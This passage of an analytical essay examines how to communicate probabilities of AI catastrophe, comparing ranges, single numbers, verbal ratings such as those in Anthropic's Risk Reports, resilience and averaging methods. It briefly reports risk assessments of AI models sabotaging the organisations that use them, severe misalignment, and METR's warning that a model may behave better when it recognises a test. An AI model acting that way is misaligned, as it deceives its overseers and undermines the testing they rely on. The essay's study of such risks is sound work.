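Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory found that adding a best estimate to a range made people more likely to favour the middle of it, and that simple graphs reduced the differences between readers. Worldviews also had less effect when researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A forecaster who has a best estimate should therefore publish it with the range and say what the range means. Someone with an imprecise credence can't follow this advice, because she has no best estimate to add. If she names one to help her readers, they will probably give it more weight than she does.

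Ranges have advantages too. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) describes three studies in which participants read mock intelligence reports. Each report gave a narrative account of the evidence and a probability, either as a single number or as a range. Participants recognised that a range expressed uncertainty, and the narrative seemed to influence their judgements less when the report gave a range.

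That could be valuable for AI, where a probability often comes with a vivid story about how the catastrophe would happen. In *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann (2007) gave readers simulated reports of terrorist threats and found that the narrative affected their sense of the risk more than the stated probability did. Less numerate readers relied on the narrative most.

In one of the three later studies, participants found the range more useful for decisions when the probability was high and the single number more useful when it was low. Most published estimates of extinction risk are low, so their readers might prefer a single number even when a range describes the evidence better.

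A forecaster can publish a range without losing readers' trust. The University of Cambridge's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* (2020) describes a series of experiments, including one on the BBC News website. Numerical ranges in news reports helped readers understand how uncertain a statistic was, and readers still trusted the data and its source. But those ranges described facts that someone had tried to measure. Readers may be less forgiving of a wide range for an event that has never happened.

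Participants in the intelligence studies who judged a forecast in hindsight tended to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible if the forecast had been a range. This leniency is fair to forecasters who were honestly uncertain, but it also gives forecasters a reason to publish a wider range than they believe, because they are then less likely to look wrong.

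## Refusing to give a number

Some people who are asked for the probability of AI catastrophe give neither a number nor a range. The LessWrong forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, declining to give an interviewer his p(doom). He was "not particularly confident" in his answer, and he thought that routinely asking people for quick estimates makes the numbers seem more important than they are. More evidence might make him confident enough to answer, but it wouldn't address his second objection.

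### What governments owe the public

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to give a number for a political reason. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government must be able to explain its use of power, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. The ban would hurt the companies and researchers who benefit from open models, and the government couldn't justify it to them just by saying that some experts put the risk of extinction at 10%. It would have to explain where the 10% came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no forecaster can do that, because there are no suitable past cases or models to base an estimate on.

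Their objection applies only to public policy. They don't mind academics forecasting extinction, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They think forecasters can keep publishing but should explain the method and evidence behind each forecast, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing this. They think officials should ignore surveys that merely combine researchers' answers. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, and they accept that forecasts of AI extinction could in theory become good enough to use.

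Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to give a number, but they still want governments to adopt policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, but they reject restricting AI development.

### Asking about policies instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, but he dislikes p(doom) too. In a thread that the LessWrong post reproduces, he compares it to "some sort of weird astrological sign". He argues that the risk depends on what people do about it, and that two people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how AI will develop. He adds that most people have no training in expressing beliefs as probabilities, and that forcing an intuition into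 a number may distort it. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

Some of these objections are reasons to give better numbers. If the risk depends on what people do, a forecaster can give one probability of catastrophe if AI companies carry on as they are and another if a treaty slows them down. A commenter under the post who thinks about preventing AI takeover uses conditional probabilities like these all the time, for example to compare worlds where one company does and doesn't have a three-year lead. Yudkowsky's point about training applies better to party guests than to professional forecasters.

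Yudkowsky also distinguishes changes in the odds from their level. Another commenter blamed the spread of p(doom) on an essay in which he had discussed humanity's chances in log-odds, a scale on which doubling the odds is always a step of the same size. He answered that he had written the essay about improving the odds and had never tried to estimate them in it. Someone can believe that a policy would double the odds of survival without knowing what those odds are. But doubling them from 1:100 to 1:50 raises the probability of survival by only about one percentage point, whereas doubling them from 1:1 to 2:1 raises it by about 17. Anyone deciding whether the policy is worth adopting therefore needs a rough idea of the starting odds.

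His policy question also has problems. Commenters asked whether he meant a policy for the United States, the United Nations or the AI companies, and why a single policy should be enough when several partial ones might work together. One compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. Another asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the probability of extinction to 10%, 1% or zero.

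A defender of the question replied that someone who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not that a new hinge will only probably work. That is a good reason to ask about policies, because the answer shows what a person thinks the danger is. Asking about policies helps less when two policies would each reduce the risk without removing it. One commenter proposed that AI should pose no greater risk than nuclear war already does. Applying this standard requires comparing two probabilities, even though it contains no number.

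### A question without a clear meaning

A person can also refuse because the question is too unclear to answer. It is unclear partly because "doom" can mean several different events, but a forecaster can solve that by naming the one she means.

A harder problem is that AI has no baseline describing a future in which nobody tries to reduce the danger. The reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay who contrasted AI with asteroids also compared it with climate change. People cause climate change too, but researchers can still describe a future in which nobody has any incentive to cut emissions, and measure climate policies against it. The reader concluded that without such a baseline, probabilities of AI catastrophe are "entirely useless".

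Refusing to give a number for lack of a baseline goes too far. The probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 needs no baseline, because it takes account of whatever people end up doing, including any safety work. The missing baseline is a problem for anyone who wants to know the risk without mitigation. An official could avoid that problem by comparing two specific policies, such as the present law with and without compulsory safety tests.

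### Ratings in words

Anthropic, where Hubinger works, has published several assessments of catastrophic risk that use words for their overall ratings. On the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI, Anthropic (2026) describes its Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk". The first of them, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, gave these ratings:

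| Threat | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| AI sabotages an organisation that uses it, making a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and dangerously speeds it up | Very low |
| People with few resources use AI to get known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups use AI to make new kinds | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

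The company uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The ratings cover the AI models it had at the time and their safeguards, so they are compatible with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which covers the next ten years and any AI that anyone builds in that time.

The summary attaches no probabilities to these words, so it's hard to say what "very low" commits Anthropic to. Anthropic does explain what would raise the risk. If AI models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people checked everything they did, it would consider catastrophic sabotage very unlikely. If the models routinely did such work with very little oversight, as senior technical staff do, it would consider sabotage "highly plausible". The likelihood would then depend on the models' goals and on how closely people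 monitored them. Readers can watch for these conditions, which they couldn't learn from a bare "25%".

The report does give a number in a footnote, however. Anthropic explains there that it is most concerned about sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more relative to its previous level. That could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.15% or from 20% to 30%, and the second increase is 200 times as large as the first. Without the starting probability, a reader can't tell how much harm the company has in mind.

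A threshold for action can also take the place of a probability. Under Anthropic's policy, when a model reaches a specified level of ability, the company must take specified steps, such as strengthening safeguards or explaining in writing how it has dealt with the risks. The company can do this without estimating the chance of catastrophe, though it still has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

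A threshold can be ambiguous, too. The version of the policy that took effect later that month referred to AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace.

### From "very low" to "low"

The same month, Anthropic assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It rated the risk from the model's misaligned actions "very low, but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The company evidently didn't think the risk had reached "low", so it had to add a clause to show the increase. The clause gives the direction of the change but not its size, so the risk might have doubled or risen a hundredfold.

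By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's different account, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's argument still supported "very low", but it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Someone who saw only the two ratings couldn't tell whether Anthropic thought a catastrophe had become more likely or had just lost confidence in its assessment. A single number has the same defect because it leaves out the weight of evidence. The February rating for new kinds of weapons avoided this defect because it came with a separate statement of the uncertainty.

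Probabilities expressed in words are also hard to combine. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe and widespread misalignment that the company doesn't know about, and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of unmitigated catastrophe from this source is at most 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If "very unlikely" means 0.1%, it is at most 0.04%. The wording is therefore consistent with a 2% chance of catastrophe from a commercial product, which most people would find alarming.

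Outsiders can still examine the reasoning behind a verbal rating. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but criticised the reasoning in several places and warned that the model might behave better when it recognises a test. A later review by METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. METR could make these useful criticisms without a probability. But its agreement with Anthropic about sabotage is hard to interpret, because one of them could take "very low" to mean a risk of one in a hundred and the other a risk of one in a hundred thousand.

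### Two words or a hundred numbers

Scott Alexander thinks people who avoid percentages still express probabilities, only less precisely. In Astral Codex Ten, he imagines a team of experts who conclude that humans are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. The same phrase would also describe reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, even though Andromeda would require new physics. The team could invent more phrases to separate the cases, but would then have to make sure that everyone understood them in the same way. "Likely" and "unlikely" give a speaker two options, he argues, while whole percentages give her a hundred. In his view, "5%" is clearer than "unlikely" and claims no more knowledge.

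Alexander is right that choosing a word doesn't make an estimate any better founded. But his argument assumes that the speaker can express her belief as a single percentage, and someone with an imprecise credence can't. A coarse word may describe her belief better than any single percentage. A range such as "roughly 1% to 20%" would too, and it shows the reader where it begins and ends. The LessWrong post recommends ranges over words because people mean different things by "probably" and "very unlikely".

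Numbers don't guarantee a shared understanding either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this bewildered experts. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer to drop the numbers. They praise the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority for its bluntness, though they strongly disagree with it.

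Khan's remark can also support giving numbers. The experts were bewildered because she had said "15%". If she had called the risk "low", people whose estimates were a thousand times smaller might have agreed with her, and nobody would have noticed the difference.

### Unknown risks and small ones

In his essay *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticises people who dismiss the danger because nobody can estimate it. He says they confuse what we can know with how probable something is. Nobody can put a precise probability on a catastrophe caused by synthetic biology, but that's no reason to skip precautions against one. Marcus himself finds it hard to think of a realistic way for AI to kill literally everyone, and he worries more about a catastrophe that kills 1% of the population or more.

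His argument works against anyone who treats an unknown risk as small, but it doesn't show which unknown risks deserve attention. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, though nobody can calculate its probability either. To explain why AI is different, Marcus offers scenarios. In one, criminals who have bet on a fall in share prices use AI to shut down the American power grid and internet. The United States wrongly blames Russia, and the conflict escalates into war. A scenario like this helps officials see where they could intervene, for instance by requiring better evidence of who was responsible before retaliating, but they can't learn from it how likely the war is. Anyone who thinks the war deserves more attention than an alien invasion has already roughly compared their probabilities.

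The decision determines how rough the comparison can be. Aryeh Englander, a graduate student whom Marcus quotes, would start by finding the probabilities at which a government's best choice changes. If the government should do the same thing at any risk between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate lies in that range, there's no point in refining the estimate.

This is a good reason to refuse a number, but it doesn't apply to every policy. For example, plausible estimates might run from 1% to 20%, and officials might think that making companies report accidents is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, and that halting AI development is worthwhile only if it is above 10%. They could require the reports without choosing a number, but to decide on the halt they would have to ask whether the risk is above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor can do without estimates partly because the policies they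 favour resemble the reporting rule.

### Who has to prove what

A government that declines to estimate the risk must still decide whether to restrict AI. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary, and even likely to increase the risk, if forecasts of extinction are so unreliable. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

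This objection is fair, because the claim that restrictions would probably make extinction more likely is itself a judgement about the probability of an unprecedented event. It needs the same kind of support that Narayanan and Kapoor demand from forecasters, but they leave their argument for it to a later essay.

Narayanan and Kapoor's better answer is that people who use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom must justify those estimates. In a footnote, they give this as their reason for examining only the biases that could make estimates too high, not too low. If anyone used low estimates to argue for such limits, those would need the same scrutiny. On this view, a government that leaves AI unrestricted merely lacks a good enough reason to coerce people. It need not assume that the risk is small, just as a court can acquit a defendant without believing he is innocent.

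A court system that acquits some guilty people, however, can still try later cases, whereas nobody would be left to learn from the mistake if a technology wrongly treated as safe killed everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge at the start of their essay that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late.

The law sometimes places the burden of proof on those it restricts. A company that wants to sell a new medicine, for example, must first show that the medicine is acceptably safe. People who never agreed to be exposed to the dangers of AI could ask for the same protection. They could add that a government that lets AI companies proceed also relies on a belief that reasonable people reject, namely that the danger is small enough to accept.

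Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a clinical trial can show a medicine to be acceptably safe, but no trial could show that AI will never cause human extinction. Requiring AI companies to prove this would amount to a permanent ban, and the same reasoning could justify banning almost any new technology. This is a strong reason not to demand proof of safety whenever someone can imagine a disaster, but it also matters how plausible the disaster is. Nearly everyone would put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions if the chance of extinction were one in a billion, but hardly anyone would if it were one in three. A government can therefore decide who bears the burden without naming a probability, but it needs some view of how large the risk is.

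## Whether a sharp number claims precise evidence

Even an official who wants a rough idea of the risk may hesitate to write "10%" in a report, because readers might think somebody has measured it. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a probability gives only the balance between the outcomes, not how much anyone knows about them. That is why his three cases, from a fair coin to an unidentified process, all get 50%. A listener who also wants to know about the evidence can ask about it separately.

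Alexander doesn't see why "0.001%" should have to come with an account of the evidence when an ordinary "no" doesn't. If someone asks him whether vaccines cause autism, he says no, based on dozens of excellent studies. He also says no if asked whether drinking monkey blood causes autism, because nobody has ever suggested it and it would be odd if it were true, and nobody would accuse him of pretending to have studied it. Similarly, a philosopher who has spent a lifetime on the existence of God and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds may both answer "I'm not sure" without misleading anyone.

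This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a forecaster is lying about her data when she says "10%", but it is less good as advice on talking to the public. Most people can roughly guess the evidence behind a "no" about vaccines, because they know that scientists have studied them. They have much less idea of the evidence behind a figure from an AI company's head of alignment, and may imagine far more research than there is. Someone who reads the figure in a headline also can't ask the forecaster how she got it, as a friend could.

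### Giving the number and its resilience

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends that forecasters give an exact best guess along with its resilience, meaning how little the guess would probably change with more evidence or thought.

Lewis gives the example of guessing, off the top of his head, that there is a 12% chance of the United Nations declaring a famine in South Sudan this year. "12%" may sound boastful, so he might be tempted to say "about 10%" or "pretty unlikely" instead. Lewis thinks the vaguer wording loses information without telling anyone how unsure he is. "Roughly 1,000", for example, could mean that the speaker doubts the last three digits or the first one. Forecasters' scores suggest that the lost information has some value. Using 10% instead of 12% to calculate the value of preventing the famine would also make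 the answer a sixth too low.

He would rather say that the chance is 12% and that he expects five more hours of work to move his estimate by six percentage points. He could also predict someone else's answer, for example by saying he is 95% confident that the median superforecaster would put the chance between 0% and 45%. He can check the first prediction by doing the work. This is useful for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe, because a forecaster can find out whether she was right about how much her estimate would move long before anyone finds out whether she was right about the catastrophe.

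These statements are easy to get wrong, though. In another of Lewis's examples, his best guess is 0.37 and he expects an hour's thought to move it up or down by a factor of two, to 0.74 or 0.185. If both were equally likely, their average would be about 0.46, and that should already be his best guess. To stay at 0.37, he must think a fall is twice as likely as a rise. Similarly, someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5%, "give or take a factor of ten", must think a fall to 0.5% is ten times as likely as a rise to 50%, and probably few people who use the phrase mean that.

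Lewis accepts that it is often a waste of time to say how far an hour's thought would change an estimate, such as when someone going into town says when they'll be back.

### Two beliefs at 10%

Resilience has an exact meaning when someone is estimating how often a repeated event happens. Suppose two engineers each think that the next machine of a certain type has a 10% chance of failing in its first year. Each spreads her credence over the possible failure rates, using what statisticians call a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which work like counts of past failures and past successes. The probability that the next machine fails is

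a / (a + b).

Each new failure adds 1 to *a*, and each new success adds 1 to *b*. One engineer's belief is Beta(1, 9) and the other's is Beta(100, 900).

| | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(100, 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next machine fails | 10% | 10% |
| Failure rates covering the middle 95% of her credence | 0.3% to 34% | 8.2% to 11.9% |
| Probability after one more failure | 18.2% | 10.1% |
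| Probability after one more success | 9.1% | 9.99% |

As Alexander points out, both engineers should bet the same way on the next machine. But a single failure nearly doubles one engineer's estimate and hardly affects the other's. A manager who has only the two 10% figures can't tell which engineer is likely to change her mind next week.

AI catastrophe fits this model only loosely. There is no series of similar trials with an underlying rate to estimate, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody could revise an estimate after "one further occurrence". A forecaster could count each year without a catastrophe as a success, but surviving a year with weak AI systems is little evidence about a year with much stronger ones. Her estimate is also more likely to change because of an argument or a laboratory experiment, and nobody knows how many failures or successes either should count as. It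 would be hard to say whether Hubinger's evidence is more like ten observations or a thousand.

The idea of expected movement does carry over. Alexander objects to people who demand "meta-probabilities", which he thinks are ill-defined outside toy situations. That may be fair if a meta-probability is a probability about the true chance of AI catastrophe, since it isn't clear that there is such a chance. Lewis's proposal doesn't need one, because a forecaster's prediction of what she will say after five more hours of work is an ordinary forecast.

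### A forecast that moved in three months

Forecasters can also misjudge their own resilience, as happened with forecasts of AI progress in 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". They had used three measures to predict when AI would be able to take over coding at a leading company: the length of the tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which they considered a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness, though they stressed that they were still very uncertain.

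In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that AI able to replace human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now Lifland and colleagues all thought it likely to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Agreement between the three methods had not prevented error, because all three set one quantity in the same model and could agree even if the rest of the model was wrong.

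The August forecasts came with wide ranges, but those ranges didn't describe resilience. Lifland gave an 80% chance that AI would take over coding between June 2027 and October 2070. This range shows how unsure he was of the date, but not how much he expected his forecast to change. A physicist can be just as unsure when a particular radioactive atom will decay, even though nothing she reads next month will change her forecast.

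The AI Futures Project's past revisions are a reason to expect its next forecast to change substantially too. According to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the model during 2025 moved its median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years. The group also reported that Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in about three months early in 2026.

A large revision may reflect the forecaster as much as the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people were making up for not updating months earlier, when AI companies were already describing how fast they were moving. He also worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, then became less comfortable with that position. He points out that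 METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and that this progress doesn't show that such automation would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything else.

A change in forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities can also change an estimate of catastrophe risk. Suppose someone gives catastrophe by 2036 a 20% chance if superhuman AI arrives before 2030, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. If her probability of early arrival rises from 30% to 80%, her probability of catastrophe rises from 7.4% to 16.4%, even though she has learned nothing about how dangerous such AI would be.

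### One number for two views

A forecaster who is torn between two views of AI can still give a single number. Suppose she gives equal weight to a view on which the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% and one on which it is 20%. The ordinary mean is

½ × 0.1% + ½ × 20% = 10.05%.

The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two figures multiplied together, is only about 1.4%.

Someone who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is should use the ordinary mean. Two bags of 1,000 balls show why. One contains a single black ball and the other contains 200. She tosses a fair coin to choose a bag, draws a ball and puts it back. If she does this 2,000 times, she will use each bag about 1,000 times and draw about 201 black balls, or 10.05%. The geometric mean would lead her to expect only 28. It would also give her about an 89% chance of drawing another colour, so her two probabilities would add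 up to only 91%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead would make them add up to 100%, but she would then expect 31 black balls, still far too few.

Combining two people's estimates is a different problem, for which logarithmic pooling (using the geometric mean of the odds) can be sensible, because the people may share evidence and neither estimate has to be one of a forecaster's own hypotheses. But once she has decided how much weight each view deserves, only one answer is consistent with the rules of probability.

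The mean can still be hard to accept when the views are many orders of magnitude apart. One sceptic of p(doom) imagines a journalist asking a cosmologist for the probability that our universe is a simulation and that someone will switch it off. The cosmologist has no idea, but the journalist insists on a number, so the cosmologist assigns a 1% chance to the risk being between 10% and 100%, another 1% to its being between 1% and 10%, and so on for a hundred steps, down to one in 10^100. The mean is about 0.43%, and a newspaper then reports that he predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown.

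The journalist's calculation is correct. Nearly all of the 0.43% comes from the top step, so the result depends on how much weight the cosmologist gave it. If he had stopped at one in ten billion and divided his credence equally among ten steps, the mean would have been 4.3%, ten times higher, even though both sets of weights are meant to express ignorance.

### The 1.6% estimate

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates argues that most people concerned about AI have overestimated the danger because they ignored how uncertain their inputs were. Bates surveyed 42 people from the AI risk community, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts, using questions based on Carlsmith's six-step model. The questions assumed that somebody invents human-level AI and covered only catastrophes caused by out-of-control AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

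Bates then picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied these answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and at least 50% in about one in twenty. The headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the simulated odds, converted back to a probability.

So many of the results were low because one low answer pulls down the whole product. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer can't raise that, even if it is 100%. Bates is right that people find this hard to intuit.

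This doesn't mean the risk is lower than they thought. When the answers are drawn independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. Uncertainty about the steps produces many very low results and a few very high ones, but their mean should stay close to 18.7%. A reader who objected to the headline put the mean of the simulations at 9.65%, so the spreadsheet may have treated the answers differently from the table of averages. Even so, 9.65% is six times the headline figure, entirely because the headline uses the geometric mean.

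Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no aliens, and quotes Alexander's explanation of it. Suppose God tossed a coin and made 10 billion alien civilisations if it landed heads and none if it landed tails. The mean is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. The mean misleads here only because it is the expected number of civilisations, and we want to know whether there are any. The probability that there are any is 50%, which is also a mean, of 100% and 0%. The risk of AI catastrophe is already the probability of something that either happens or doesn't, so its mean is the figure we want.

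The geometric mean also depends on how a forecaster divides her uncertainty. In each row of this table, someone picks one of two bags at random and draws a ball, and the overall chance of drawing black is 10%.

| How the bag is chosen | Mean | Geometric mean, from the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a bag with 9.9% black balls, 50% chance of one with 10.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% chance of a bag with 1%, 50% chance of one with 19% | 10% | 4.6% |
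| 90% chance of a bag with 0.1%, 10% chance of one with 99.1% | 10% | 0.3% |

A person betting on black should accept the same odds every time. "We probably live in a low-risk world" describes the last row much better than the first, but that difference depends on which fact about the bags we treat as fixed.

Bates puts less weight on the 1.6% than on the spread of results, and this part of the essay is more convincing. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, but only because a careless electrician may have wired it. If he did, the chance is 50%, and if he didn't, it is 1%. The owner should bet as if the chance of fire is 10%, but she should also find out who did the wiring, which she wouldn't know to do from the 10% alone.

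The essay won a $25,000 third prize, but Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Bates also admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the answers to different steps are related. Someone who thinks AI is hard to align may well think it is hard to contain too. Picking each answer separately combines one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containment, which produces forecasts that nobody in the survey believed. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%.

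### What listeners infer from exact figures

Even if Alexander is right about what a probability means, listeners may still draw the wrong conclusion from one. Similarly, someone who says "I ate some of the biscuits" after eating all of them has said something true, but she knows people will think some are left.

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested what people infer from exact numbers. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers judged answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. Some answers were exact and others rounded, such as 2,611 miles and 2,600 miles (an example from InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*). The volunteers thought people who gave more exact answers were more confident. In another experiment, 163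 people guessed prices in a game played for money. They heard suggestions such as "$60" or "$63" from an audience, then chose whose advice to take in later rounds. They preferred people who had been more precise.

Readers have some reason to treat a precise number as a sign of confidence and knowledge. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that, when people made estimates under uncertainty, the number of significant figures helped predict how confident they were, even after accounting for the confidence they stated. More precise estimates also tended to be more accurate. For example, someone who gives a distance as "2,611 miles" has often looked it up.

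Zhang and Schwarz (2013) explain the influence of exact figures by a rule of ordinary conversation, that people give only as much detail as they can justify. But exactness doesn't influence listeners who have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty. *Context, precision, and social perception* reports two experiments in which exact and approximate numbers, such as "forty-nine minutes" and "around fifty minutes", gave different impressions of a speaker, and these impressions depended on the context.

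Similar reasoning may apply to probabilities. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* suggests that people may take a single numerical probability as a sign of expertise, unless the precision seems unwarranted. This somewhat supports Gold's worry about Hubinger's post. Hubinger is Anthropic's alignment lead, so readers have little reason to doubt his expertise, and most can't tell how much precision the subject allows.

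But the experiments with distances and prices compared exact numbers with round ones, and most published estimates of AI catastrophe are round, such as 10%, 20%, 25% or 50%. If people interpret probabilities as they interpret distances, they should take a very inexact figure like "more than 10%" for a rough guess. They may interpret a figure for an unprecedented catastrophe differently, though, because somebody could know the true distance or price.

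The results are more of a problem for Lewis. A forecaster who replaces "about 10%" with "12%" will probably seem more confident, even though she only wanted to keep information that rounding would lose. She can correct that impression by saying how much she expects the figure to change. But if a journalist then quotes only the 12%, readers may be worse informed than if the forecaster had rounded it.

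### When there is no best guess

Alexander and Lewis both begin with someone who already has a number. Alexander says that if she has reached a specific number, stating it doesn't amount to claiming expertise. Lewis discusses what to do if her best guess is 0.37. DiGiovanni considers people who haven't reached a number.

He distinguishes an imprecise credence from one that is merely easy to shift, and Lewis's own example shows why. Asked whether it is before noon in a place he has never heard of, Lewis might say 50% and expect a few seconds online to move this almost to 0% or 100%, so his credence is sharp but has hardly any resilience. Someone else may study whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of extinction, find that she can't say, and expect to be in the same position after another ten years. Her state of mind is very resilient, but she can't use Lewis's formula, "12%,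 but I'd expect to move by 6%", because she has no sharp number to put in place of the 12%. Mild sweetening, the test with a small piece of extra evidence, would also distinguish the two cases.

Defenders of sharp credences can answer that she must find some numbers in her range more plausible than others. She might suspect, for instance, that with more thought she would be more likely to settle on 0.45 than on 0.65. She could then weight each number by its plausibility and take the mean, as the forecaster with two views of AI did.

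DiGiovanni accepts that she may have such hunches and can update on them as evidence. But she would have to update every distribution in her representor, and the distributions might still differ afterwards. He also doubts that hunches about unfamiliar subjects are reliable enough to settle the matter. He cites Tetlock's finding that dart-throwing chimpanzees would beat undergraduates at forecasting, and research showing that people can be systematically overconfident about the stock market. He concludes only that we may not know how to weigh the reasons for and against trusting intuitions about the far future, not that these intuitions are worse than chance.

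She could avoid relying on hunches by giving every number in her range equal weight, but she would then have to decide what to weight equally. Lowering all of Carlsmith's inputs by 15 percentage points gave 0.8%, and raising them by the same amount gave 18.4%. The midpoint of those results is 9.6%. If she instead takes the midpoint of each input and then multiplies, she gets about 5%. Both methods treat the low and high cases equally, yet one answer is almost twice the other. The cosmologist had the same problem when he tried to use equal weights to represent his ignorance.

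This objection is strongest when a forecaster has no view about the weights. It is weaker when she has a mild preference, because a bare range leaves that preference out. DiGiovanni replies that a single number leaves out the fact that the forecaster couldn't justify the weights behind it. She can include both in a published estimate, for example by writing "roughly 2% to 40%, and I don't expect more reading to narrow it much; if you need one number, I'd say 10%, but I wouldn't defend it against 5% or 20%." Readers learn more from this than from "10%" or "2% to 40%", and it doesn't commit her to a best guess she doesn't have.

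Alexander and Lewis have largely answered the charge that reporting a single number is falsely precise. A forecaster with a credence of 0.1 can honestly say "10%", as long as she also says how easily her credence could change. But they have not shown that her evidence should have led her to 0.1, or to any other single number, because describing a probability as a balance of considerations doesn't tell her how to weigh them.

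## Whether sharp numbers can be checked

A forecaster who can't derive 0.1 from her evidence may still be able to defend it by pointing to her record. If her sharp numbers have done well on hundreds of past events, people have some reason to trust her next one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records have been invaluable in forecasting world politics, but they deny that a record can show whom to trust about AI catastrophe.

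### How to grade a probability

A single outcome is a poor test of a probability. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the forecaster may have judged badly or been unlucky. Luck tends to even out over many forecasts, and a scoring rule measures how accurate they were.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2017. If he had lost it, the forecaster would have scored (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. He kept it, so she would have scored (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36.

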